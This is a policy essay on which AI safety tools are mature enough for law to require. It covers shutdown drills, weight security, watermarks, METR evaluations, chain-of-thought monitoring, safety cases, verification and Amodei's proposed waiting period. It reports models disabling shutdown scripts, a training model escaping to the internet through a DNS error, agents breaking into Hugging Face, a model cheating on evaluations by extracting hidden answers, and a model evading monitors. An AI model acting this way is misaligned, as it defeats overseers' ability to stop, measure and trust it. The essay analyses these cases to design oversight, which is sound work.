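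The law was in force from 2003 to 2019, but the state never implemented it, as Giffords' *Smart Guns in New Jersey* notes. The law was probably not the only obstacle to smart guns, since many gun owners doubted that a pistol with electronics would fire in an emergency. But even its supporters came to think it had backfired. Gordon Johnson, a sponsor of the replacement, said the prohibition on other handguns had "in effect, restricted consumer access to personalized handguns", according to the New Jersey Assembly Democrats.

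Governor Phil Murphy signed the new law in July 2019. It removed the future ban on ordinary handguns and created a commission to set performance standards for smart guns and list those that met them. Once the commission approves a model, dealers must offer at least one approved gun for sale, but they may keep selling ordinary handguns. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, opposed this version too. Its *New Jersey Legislature Passes Smart Gun Legislation* (2019) called the law part of a "gun ban agenda" and argued that there was probably no market for a product that a state had to force businesses to sell. Although the change did not win over opponents, it gave them much less reason to stop the first smart gun sale.

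A carmaker that did no research would still have faced the Clean Air Act's 1975 limits, whereas gun makers could most reliably avoid the requirement in New Jersey's original law by not inventing the technology. An AI law would have the same flaw as New Jersey's if it required a reliable shutdown mechanism as soon as any developer had demonstrated one. A developer that disliked the requirement could delay it by keeping its own progress quiet.

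### Four conditions for requiring a technology in advance

Technology forcing seems to work best when the target is measurable, engineers have a plausible way to reach it, officials can extend the deadline if the work takes longer than expected, and the result is tolerable if the technology never arrives. The Clean Air Act met all four conditions, while the airbag rule and the smart-gun law each had a serious weakness in one of them.

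| Rule | Measurable target | Technical route | Deadline | Position without the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust, 1970 | Grams per mile, with a set test | Converters, under study since the 1950s | Fixed, but the EPA could suspend it for a year | Cars stay on sale, with interim limits |
| Airbags, 1970 | Unreliable until the department specified a better dummy | Working prototypes | Fixed, but the agency could keep moving it | Cars stay on sale, with seat belts |
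| Weakened bacteria, 1976 | A survival limit of one in 100 million | Further weakening of a familiar strain | None; the work waited for certification | One class of experiments stays halted |
| Smart guns, 2002 | A legal definition that officials applied to each model | A working pistol by 2014 | Began only when a smart gun went on sale | Ordinary handguns stay on sale |

These four cases suggest that a deadline can be too easy to postpone, though four cases cannot prove a general rule, particularly when they are well known because of how they turned out. If the regulator can postpone a deadline without anyone else's approval, as the car safety agency could, companies may put their effort into getting a postponement. The EPA's interim limits of 1973 avoided much of this problem, because carmakers that gained an extra year still had to install cleaner equipment in the meantime.

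Extending a deadline is more dangerous when a single failure could be irreversible. A year's extension for car exhaust meant somewhat more smog, which cleaner cars could reduce later. If the danger is an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody can stop, an extension lets people keep running the risk that the technology was supposed to remove. The D.C. Circuit favoured delay because wrongly refusing it would have done more harm than wrongly granting it. With an irreversible danger, wrongly granting a delay could easily do more harm, and the activity would then have to wait until the technology existed, as some DNA experiments did.

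In three of the four cases, people could keep using the existing product if the new technology never came. Where the existing product is itself the danger, the fallback has to be a halt, and people must be willing to accept it for as long as it lasts. Biologists could accept their halt fairly easily because it affected only one class of experiments and ended within about a year. A halt in frontier AI training would affect far more people, and those who think the danger is remote would have little reason to accept it.

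A measurable target is still necessary, but it has to be based on a milder sign of trouble, such as bacteria that survive in a flask. The EPA could learn a lot from the 499 test cars that missed its limits, because those failures did no lasting harm.

A plausible technical route matters even more in this situation, because without one the halt has no foreseeable end. Curtiss's team knew many ways to weaken *E. coli* and could check each attempt within days. Researchers have no comparably settled method for controlling AI systems more capable than themselves, so a rule that made developers wait for one might last for decades. Where an AI failure can be corrected, as with a chatbot that defames people, a legislature could leave the product on sale with interim limits and a firm deadline for improvement, much as Congress and the EPA did with cars.

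## Which AI safety tools are ready to be required

A legislature can require a safety tool with some confidence if developers know how to build it and an inspector can tell whether it works. In late 2026, an off switch on a company's own servers meets both conditions. A proof that a frontier model will never cause harm meets neither, and most tools fall in between. Much of the newest evidence comes from OpenAI, which rebuilt its safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face. This evidence is unusually detailed, but most of it is the company's own account of its systems.

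### Shutdown mechanisms

A model on a company's servers can produce output only while the company's software runs it, so a shutdown mechanism should work as long as the model can't reach the controls. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), from the non-profit Palisade Research, tested what happens when a model can reach them. The researchers gave models simple maths problems and warned them that a script would switch off their computer before they had finished. Some models disabled the script, in as many as 97 per cent of runs in certain versions of the test.

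OpenAI has since put its stop control in the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own switches. The system, called the Control Room, halts further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家. A law could require such a control and set a time limit, which an inspector could check by ordering a drill and timing it. Miotti, who also wants a worldwide cap on training compute, proposes in *Taking control* (2025) that regulators hold such drills to learn how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

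Stopping an AI system takes less time than noticing that it needs to be stopped. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training exploited an error in OpenAI's DNS settings, which translate website names into network addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. A 35-second limit on carrying out a stop order would do little good if staff took hours to notice they needed to give one. A better rule would measure the time from when an agent does something forbidden, and an inspector could test compliance by staging a harmless breach without warning the staff on duty.

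The AI Kill Switch Act would leave details like these to the Department of Homeland Security. A shutdown drill can't include copies on unknown machines, so for now a law has to limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, as the final text of SB 1047 did.

### Protection of model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's off switch or monitoring. Developers protect weights by encrypting them, restricting which people and programs can read them, and limiting how much data can leave the data centre. Limiting outgoing data works because the weight files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the outgoing connection carried at most 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy it. Anthropic announced bandwidth limits of this kind in May 2025.

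According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with its flagship model in September 2026, the company encrypted the model's checkpoints (copies saved during training) and tightened access to them during development. Existing laws already address some of this security. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful models. OpenAI matched its own processes to both laws in a May 2026 governance framework.

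Security auditors have established methods, such as reading access logs, checking settings and hiring hackers to attempt a theft, but they would still need to know which attackers a developer must keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments. A law could reasonably require one of the middle levels. The highest would need substantial further research, so requiring it now would be technology forcing. The law would also have to exempt weights that a developer publishes deliberately.

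### Provenance marks on AI output

A provenance mark shows that a machine made a piece of text, an image or a recording. It can be a signed record attached to the file or a watermark, a pattern in the content itself. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple watermark for text in 2023. For each new token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary randomly into two halves, then makes the model more likely to choose from one of them. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured half.

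In 200 tokens of ordinary human writing, about 100 should come from that half, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7

A count of 130 such tokens is more than four standard deviations above average and would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. In a 20-token message, the same proportion would be 13 tokens, and chance would produce at least that many about 13 per cent of the time. The method therefore works much better on essays than on short messages. Google DeepMind tried a more elaborate version on nearly 20 million Gemini chatbot responses and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users' ratings hardly changed.

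The EU, California and China have all passed laws that require marks on some AI output. An inspector can check compliance by generating a thousand images and running a detector for the marks on them. The EU's rule does not amount to a ban, because providers have to make marks robust only "as far as this is technically feasible".

Marks are easy to remove, however. Rewording a text weakens its watermark, a screenshot discards the attached record, and people who run an open-weight model can turn the watermark off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts chaired by Bengio, notes that skilled users can often remove marks. Websites lose them too. When the Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial. California will require large platforms to preserve and display such records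 from 2027. Marks can help people recognise a fake, one of Russell's aims, but they don't make a model less able to break into a computer.

### Capability evaluations and an unstable score

A law can require developers to test their models and report the results, as the EU does for the largest models. It can also use a score to determine whether a developer needs a licence or has to stop. A score used that way has to be stable, and one of the best-known measures of AI capability is currently unstable.

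METR tests how well models complete software tasks that it has also timed skilled people doing. Its headline figure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The figure refers to human working time and not to how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

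chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If a model passes nearly every task in the set, the estimate of *h* depends on a few of the longest tasks, and a change in how testers score those can move it a long way.

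In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended on how METR treated cheating attempts. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical law that covers any model with a horizon above 24 hours.

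| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent range | Result under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Exempt on the estimate, but the range crosses the limit |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Covered on the estimate, but the range crosses the limit |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests measure reliably | Covered |

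METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. If cheating counts as failure, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

A legislature could write one rule for scoring cheating into the law, but every option has a flaw. If cheating counts as failure, a model can stay under the limit by cheating more, and its score will rise whenever testers fail to notice. If cheating counts as success, a model that stole the answer gets the same credit as one that did weeks of engineering. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of METR's most informative long tasks. The cheating rate may also depend on how testers word their instructions, so two competent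 laboratories could score the same model differently. A developer who lost a licence this way could make much the same complaint as the carmakers made about the crash-test dummy.

Earlier estimates had narrower ranges. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 OpenAI coding model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with eight times for Sol under the usual rule and nearly 900 times when METR left out the cheating. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare. At $100 an hour, timing one skilled person on a 300-hour task would cost $30,000.

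METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. This is a sensible way for experts to reason, and a law could require developers to obtain such an opinion. But a court could not treat an expert's judgment like an emissions reading in grams per mile.

### Perplexity as an alternative threshold

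OpenAI has proposed a different measure for shared limits on how capable AI may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

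A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. The kind of cheating METR found is less of a problem with this measure, because the model has no task to complete.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges the figures are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in 64. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 64. If the other splits it into three equally likely tokens, its perplexity is 4, although both models predicted the word equally well. A regulator could correct for this by measuring perplexity per letter, and could keep the test text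 secret so that developers don't train on it.

Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, a problem that would be harder to fix. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity could become a repeatable measure, but it may reveal little about the harm the law is meant to prevent.

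### Why passing a test proves little

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at lower speeds, because a slower crash involves less force. Regulators can therefore generalise from one crash test, but nobody has a theory that lets them do the same for large neural networks. In the paper's example, a regulator tests a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. If every dangerous request on the list happens to contain the word "help", the toy can pass by refusing any request with that word, and still explain bomb-making to a child who asks without using it.

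Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that, without a major technical advance, a person should approve the decisions of any high-risk system. Requiring this would effectively ban such systems from making decisions autonomously. Their argument is a strong reason not to treat passing a test as a guarantee, but failing one is still just as informative.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company found during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, after its tests before deployment had missed them. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models can now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. A law could therefore impose extra duties when a test finds a danger, such as stronger security for a model that proves good at hacking, but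 still require basic precautions when a test finds none.

An inspector can check which tests a developer ran, how long testers had and whether they could use the model without its safeguards, and can repeat some of the work. Evaluators currently have limited independence. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff the right to approve the report. METR says that OpenAI did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could give evaluators access and the right to publish, which would improve the evidence even if the science stayed the same.

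### Monitoring written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can read these steps and raise an alarm if they mention, say, a plan to get around a security control. OpenAI's system also uses classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators that examine its actions. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it covers.

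OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system. Business Today reports that in the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though the engineers knew about that incident when they built the system. The September breach is better evidence, because nobody had planned it and the alert came during the run.

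A law could require developers to monitor every internal agent that uses tools, keep records that agents can't alter, and respond to alerts within a set time. An inspector could test the monitors with recordings of known misbehaviour and count how many they catch. Requiring monitors to catch a minimum share would be riskier, because the share they catch may fall for reasons the developer doesn't yet understand.

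That share appears to have fallen for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now".

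Other results for Astra were better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for Sol, and its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests that told the model to evade. Better behaviour probably explains some of the drop in flags, but a model that reveals less of its reasoning could also produce fewer. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR said it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. Testers who see only the finished model can't tell which explanation is right, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

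Some safety researchers also objected to Astra's use of looped transformers, which can do more of their processing without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that critics feared other companies would extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

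A standard that set a minimum level of readability would be a de facto ban on any architecture whose models could not reach it, even if the law never mentioned that architecture. OpenAI wants monitorability to be the main criterion for passing the first capability threshold, but it has not published a figure. Without one, neither developers nor officials can tell whether the next model would pass.

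One narrower rule is ready, which is to keep a model's chain of thought from the automated graders used in training. Training that penalises a model for what it writes in its chain of thought may teach it to leave things out of that reasoning. OpenAI recommends this practice, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and an inspector could check the training code to see whether a developer follows it.

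### Interpretability

If written reasoning becomes less informative, researchers will have to rely more on interpretability. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a pattern of activity inside a model, or they can trace the steps by which the model reached an answer. OpenAI already uses probes in its monitoring, but tracing is less mature. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

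In another Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. Four teams and one artificial goal are thin evidence, but the result supports giving auditors a legal right to examine the weights. Auditors who find no hidden goal may still have missed one, so the result doesn't support a rule that models must contain none.

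### Safety cases

A safety case combines evidence from all these tools into one argument. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applies the idea to training as well as deployment. In earlier work, AISI reasoned that existing models could not cause certain extreme harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so a developer could base its safety case on capability evaluations. Much stronger models would need other arguments. Safety cases about hacking already need them, because Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. A case for using Astra therefore has to show that the safeguards work.

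*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Korbak, then at AISI, and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that a company uses internally and that might try to smuggle out data. One team plays the attacker and gets the model to try its best to steal the data, while another runs the safeguards. The argument then depends on three claims: that the attackers drew out the model's full ability, that the safeguards work as well in real use as in the exercise, and that the developer estimated the remaining risk cautiously. If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each claim, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85 per cent. That may be enough for an agent that handles office files, but hardly for one that could steal its own weights.

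On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further than most bills in one respect, by saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models grow. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

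Several of the guidelines would make good rules by themselves. OpenAI wants developers to store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can edit, to attack their own containment systems to find gaps, and to set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is in a test before training has to stop. It also now thinks developers should do frontier training without live internet access. An inspector can check the storage and the network connection directly. The limit on test recognition is harder to turn into a rule, because somebody has to choose the number and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

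Judging a safety case, the whole argument that a system is safe, is harder still. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, presents safety cases as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers but lists open questions about method and practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers their use in government regulation and in companies' own decisions, and sets out what still has to happen first. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on the practice of older safety-critical industries to rethink how AI developers should build them.

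For now, a law could require a developer to write a safety case before each stage, have an outsider review it, and revise it after an incident. The reviewer could identify missing evidence and weak steps that the developer has an incentive to overlook. If the law also barred training until an official accepted the case, it would create a licence without settled criteria for granting it.

### Formal verification and Guaranteed Safe AI

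Formal verification would give much stronger evidence, but engineers have achieved it only for small or carefully designed systems. A team led by Gerwin Klein proved in 2009 that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took some 20 person-years. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks that help drones avoid collisions. Each network had about 13,000 parameters, while a frontier model may have a trillion.

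Stanovsky and colleagues call the verification of large models intractable. They note that even proving that a language model always begins a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every such problem efficiently. This describes the worst case, and engineers often solve large NP-complete problems in practice. A programmer could also avoid this particular problem by adding a few lines of ordinary code to capitalise every sentence after the model writes it, and could prove that code correct without analysing the model.

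*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio and Russell, develops a more ambitious plan for obtaining guarantees, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of showing that failure is impossible.

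For an AI system that controls batteries on an electricity grid, the world model would consist of equations for supply, demand and power flow, with allowances for faults and bad forecasts. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Before the system could act, the verifier would have to prove that the action kept the chance of leaving that range below a set limit. A law could require such a proof, and an inspector could check it with a small, trusted program even if a far more complicated system had found it.

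Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two parts for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, and that the worst threats involve systems too complex to model in enough detail. Proving that a chemical will harm nobody, for instance, would require a mathematical description of the human body. A specification for a general assistant would have to define harm for every conversation it might have, including harm from persuasion, bad advice and help that is dangerous only when combined with something else.

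The effect on the guarantee is easy to calculate. If the proof limits the chance of failure to *ε*, and there is a chance *δ* that the world model or specification is wrong in a way that matters, then the overall chance of harm is only known to be below

*ε* + *δ*

If *ε* is one in 100 million and *δ* is one in 100, the guarantee is barely better than one in 100. More powerful proof software reduces *ε* but leaves *δ* almost unchanged.

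Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. Where scientists are unsure, it can include several possible behaviours, and the verifier can approve only actions that are safe under all of them. A specification can also prohibit something narrower than harm, such as sending data to an unapproved address. These answers work well for the electricity grid. For a general assistant, though, a model broad enough to cover everything that might happen would probably lead the verifier to reject nearly every action.

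Progress since 2024 has mostly made proofs easier to produce. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checked solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and similar tools should reduce the labour needed for a proof like seL4's. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that grew out of the same ideas. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of how networks worked to prove minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. But these transformers only had to pick the largest number from a short list, a far simpler task than holding a conversation about chemistry.

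Verification could be useful sooner for the ordinary software around a model. Amazon's cloud business runs about a billion automated logical checks a day on customers' access settings, as Neha Rungta described in 2022. A similar check might have found the DNS error that let OpenAI's model reach the internet in September. Nobody can yet verify the model itself, but legislators could require developers to verify the network settings of their largest training clusters, where the desired result can be stated precisely.

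### The tools sorted by readiness

The table places each tool by the strongest rule that the evidence of late 2026 supports.

| Readiness | Tool | What a law could require | How an inspector could check | What a law could not yet enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be required now | Shutdown mechanisms | A control that agents can't reach, with a time limit, for copies on the developer's systems | Unannounced, timed drills | Stopping copies on unknown machines |
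| Can be required now | Protection of weights | Encryption, access limits and a named level of security for unpublished weights | Logs, settings and attempted break-ins | Security against the most capable governments |
| Can be required now | Provenance marks | Detectable marks on output from the developer's own services | Sample output and a detector | Marks that nobody can remove |
| Can be required as a process without a fixed result | Capability evaluations | Tests, outside access and publication, with duties if a danger appears | Test records and repeat tests | A score that proves a model safe, or a limit based on time horizon |
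| Can be required as a process without a fixed result | Monitoring of written reasoning | Coverage of internal agents, secure records and response times | Recordings of known misbehaviour; training code | A minimum share of misbehaviour that monitors must catch |
| Can be required as a process without a fixed result | Safety cases | A written case and outside review before each stage | The evidence behind each claim | Approval that depends on an agreed standard of proof |
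| Cannot yet support a pass-or-fail rule | Interpretability | Access to weights for auditors | Whether auditors received access | Proof that a model has no hidden goals |
| Cannot yet support a pass-or-fail rule | Formal verification of a frontier model | Proofs for the surrounding software only | A program that checks the proofs | A guarantee that the model will do no harm |

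## Whether rules should wait for the tools

Most AI safety tools are not ready for a strict legal requirement, so legislators have to decide what the law should do in the meantime. Some people would wait to regulate until technical standards exist. Others would require the safety measures developers can already take and tighten the rules later. A third group would halt the dangerous work until better tools arrive, and a fourth would build up the government's ability to regulate before it regulates much.

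### Waiting for standards

The case for waiting has three premises. A company can't reliably comply with a general demand for safety until somebody has worked out in detail what it requires. Rules written before then tend to target the wrong things and are hard to change. Meanwhile, existing law, mainly liability for harm, protects the public well enough. If all three are true, a duty should start only when the standards behind it are finished.

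The European Union has done this with part of its AI Act. The duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

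Unfinished standards were the main official reason for the delay. The Act states its requirements broadly (a high-risk system must be suitably accurate and robust, for example) and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows one, regulators presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. The Commission had asked for these standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it blamed the missing standards and the national governments that had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause.

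Compliance was still possible without harmonised standards, which are voluntary. A company could have tried to show by other means that it met the general requirements, though this would have cost more and carried more risk that a regulator would disagree. The Commission could also have written substitute specifications itself. The EU waited for standards on recruitment software, but its duties for general-purpose models started on time in August 2025, with a code of practice standing in for the missing harmonised standards.

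The Commission first wanted the high-risk duties to start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. Leaving the start date open until the standards were ready would have had a weakness like that of New Jersey's smart-gun law, because companies send many of the experts who write the standards and could have delayed the duties by working slowly.

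Russell once made a similar point about AI that might escape human control. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that a regulation requiring AI systems to be "safe and controllable" would have no force yet, because the words lacked a precise meaning and engineers had no widely known way to achieve the result. In 2023 he still expected provably safe AI to come later, and thought governments could mandate it once researchers had developed it, but he wanted "real regulation" until then. This is compatible with his earlier statement because the rules he proposed in 2023 covered particular acts that a tester can check for. But by then he saw the missing method as a reason for developers not to release the product, rather than as a reason a rule would be empty.

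American supporters of waiting rely more on the courts. Dean Ball's *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional in October 2025, proposes a three-year "learning period" in which states could not pass certain kinds of AI law. Courts would still apply ordinary liability law when someone was harmed. Frontier developers would have to publish how they test for dangers and reduce them, and companies with widely used chatbots would have to publish how they intend the chatbots to behave, but no rule would govern development itself. One reason for such restraint, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, is that many bills treat AI as one unchanging technology, so their definitions may not fit the next generation of models.

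The main weakness of this position is that the standards may not arrive. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks research alone could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks. Companies also have little reason to hurry a standard that will give them new duties, as carmakers showed in the 1960s. Supporters can answer that the wait may have a fixed end, like the EU's, but the EU had also fixed its original dates, and it postponed the first of them less than a week before it was due.

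### Requiring what works now

People who want rules now accept that the tools are immature. They believe that some tools already work well enough to require, that people find a rule's faults faster by using it than by studying it, and that the government can revise the rules about as fast as the evidence comes in. They conclude that the law should start by requiring what developers can already do and require more as the tools improve.

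Karnofsky thinks AI companies should develop their safety commitments the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, watching it fail and fixing it. These commitments include promises to apply certain safeguards if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. The first versions will be vague and poorly justified, so he suggests that critics ask how often a company revises its commitments and whether it ever resolves the questions it has listed as open. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, was writing mostly about voluntary measures. The method is riskier in law, because Congress can't rewrite a law in a week, as a company can with its own policy.

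Amodei's demands for regulation have grown. In June 2025 he asked for a national transparency standard that would have developers disclose how they test for and reduce risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later he wanted mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block a model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* attributes the change to his company's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had alarmed the security industry. On 30 November 2026 he set out five principles for a law that would also govern what happens inside the laboratory before a model is released.

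The table draws on Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese outlet, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Principle | What developers would have to do | Kind of rule | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security when they start training a frontier model, start using it internally or release it; report serious incidents | Process standard | Nobody, under this principle alone |
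| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by an agency or a licensed outsider, covering biology, hacking, loss of control and national security | Process standard backed by orders | Regulators, if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators access close to an employee's | Process standard | Nobody, under this principle alone |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one | Short moratorium | The law itself; an agency could extend the wait |
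| Pacing | Match each rise in capability past a threshold with better safety and security | Performance standard, still without figures | Regulators, who could block training or deployment |

The law would bind only frontier companies. States could mostly set stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### Whether a 60-day wait is a standard or a moratorium

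Amodei's speed limit is a moratorium in the sense used above. It bars a company from using a new model to make its successor more capable until a set date, however well the company has tested or contained the model. The moratorium is narrow because the company could still sell the model, use it for safety work and continue its other research with older models. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but his speed limit would pause one part of it after every major advance.

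If the agency could extend the wait until the developer had shown that the model was safe to use in research, the wait would in effect become a licensing requirement. Mynavi News reports that the agency would extend the wait at its own discretion, so an actual bill would have to specify the grounds for an extension.

A moratorium has a great advantage when the tools are poor because nobody has to judge whether the model is safe. An inspector needs the date training finished and a record of how the company used the model. The wait also gives researchers time to study the model.

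The effect on speed depends on how much of the work AI does. Take the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor by itself. If the building takes *d* days and the wait lasts *w* days, then

generations a year = 365 ÷ (*d* + *w*)

| Length of the wait | Generations a year if building takes 180 days | Generations a year if building takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 36.5 |
| 14 days, Anthropic's own trial | 1.9 | 15.2 |
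| 60 days | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 180 days | 1.0 | 1.9 |

A 90-day wait would cut the speed of the slow process by a third and that of the fast one by nine-tenths, so it restrains a runaway process much more than ordinary progress. These figures overstate the effect on today's companies, whose staff could keep building the next model with the previous one's help. Critics find the wait too short because, even with 90 days between generations, the fast process would produce nearly four generations a year.

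The exemption for safety work would be hard to police. Teaching a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it safer but also more useful to the team building its successor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work in its voluntary trial, and that no outsider saw the original November date for the training run Anthropic says it has postponed. These are good objections to a voluntary wait, but a compulsory one with embedded evaluators would partly answer them, because the evaluators could see the training schedule and the usage records.

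### OpenAI's common limits

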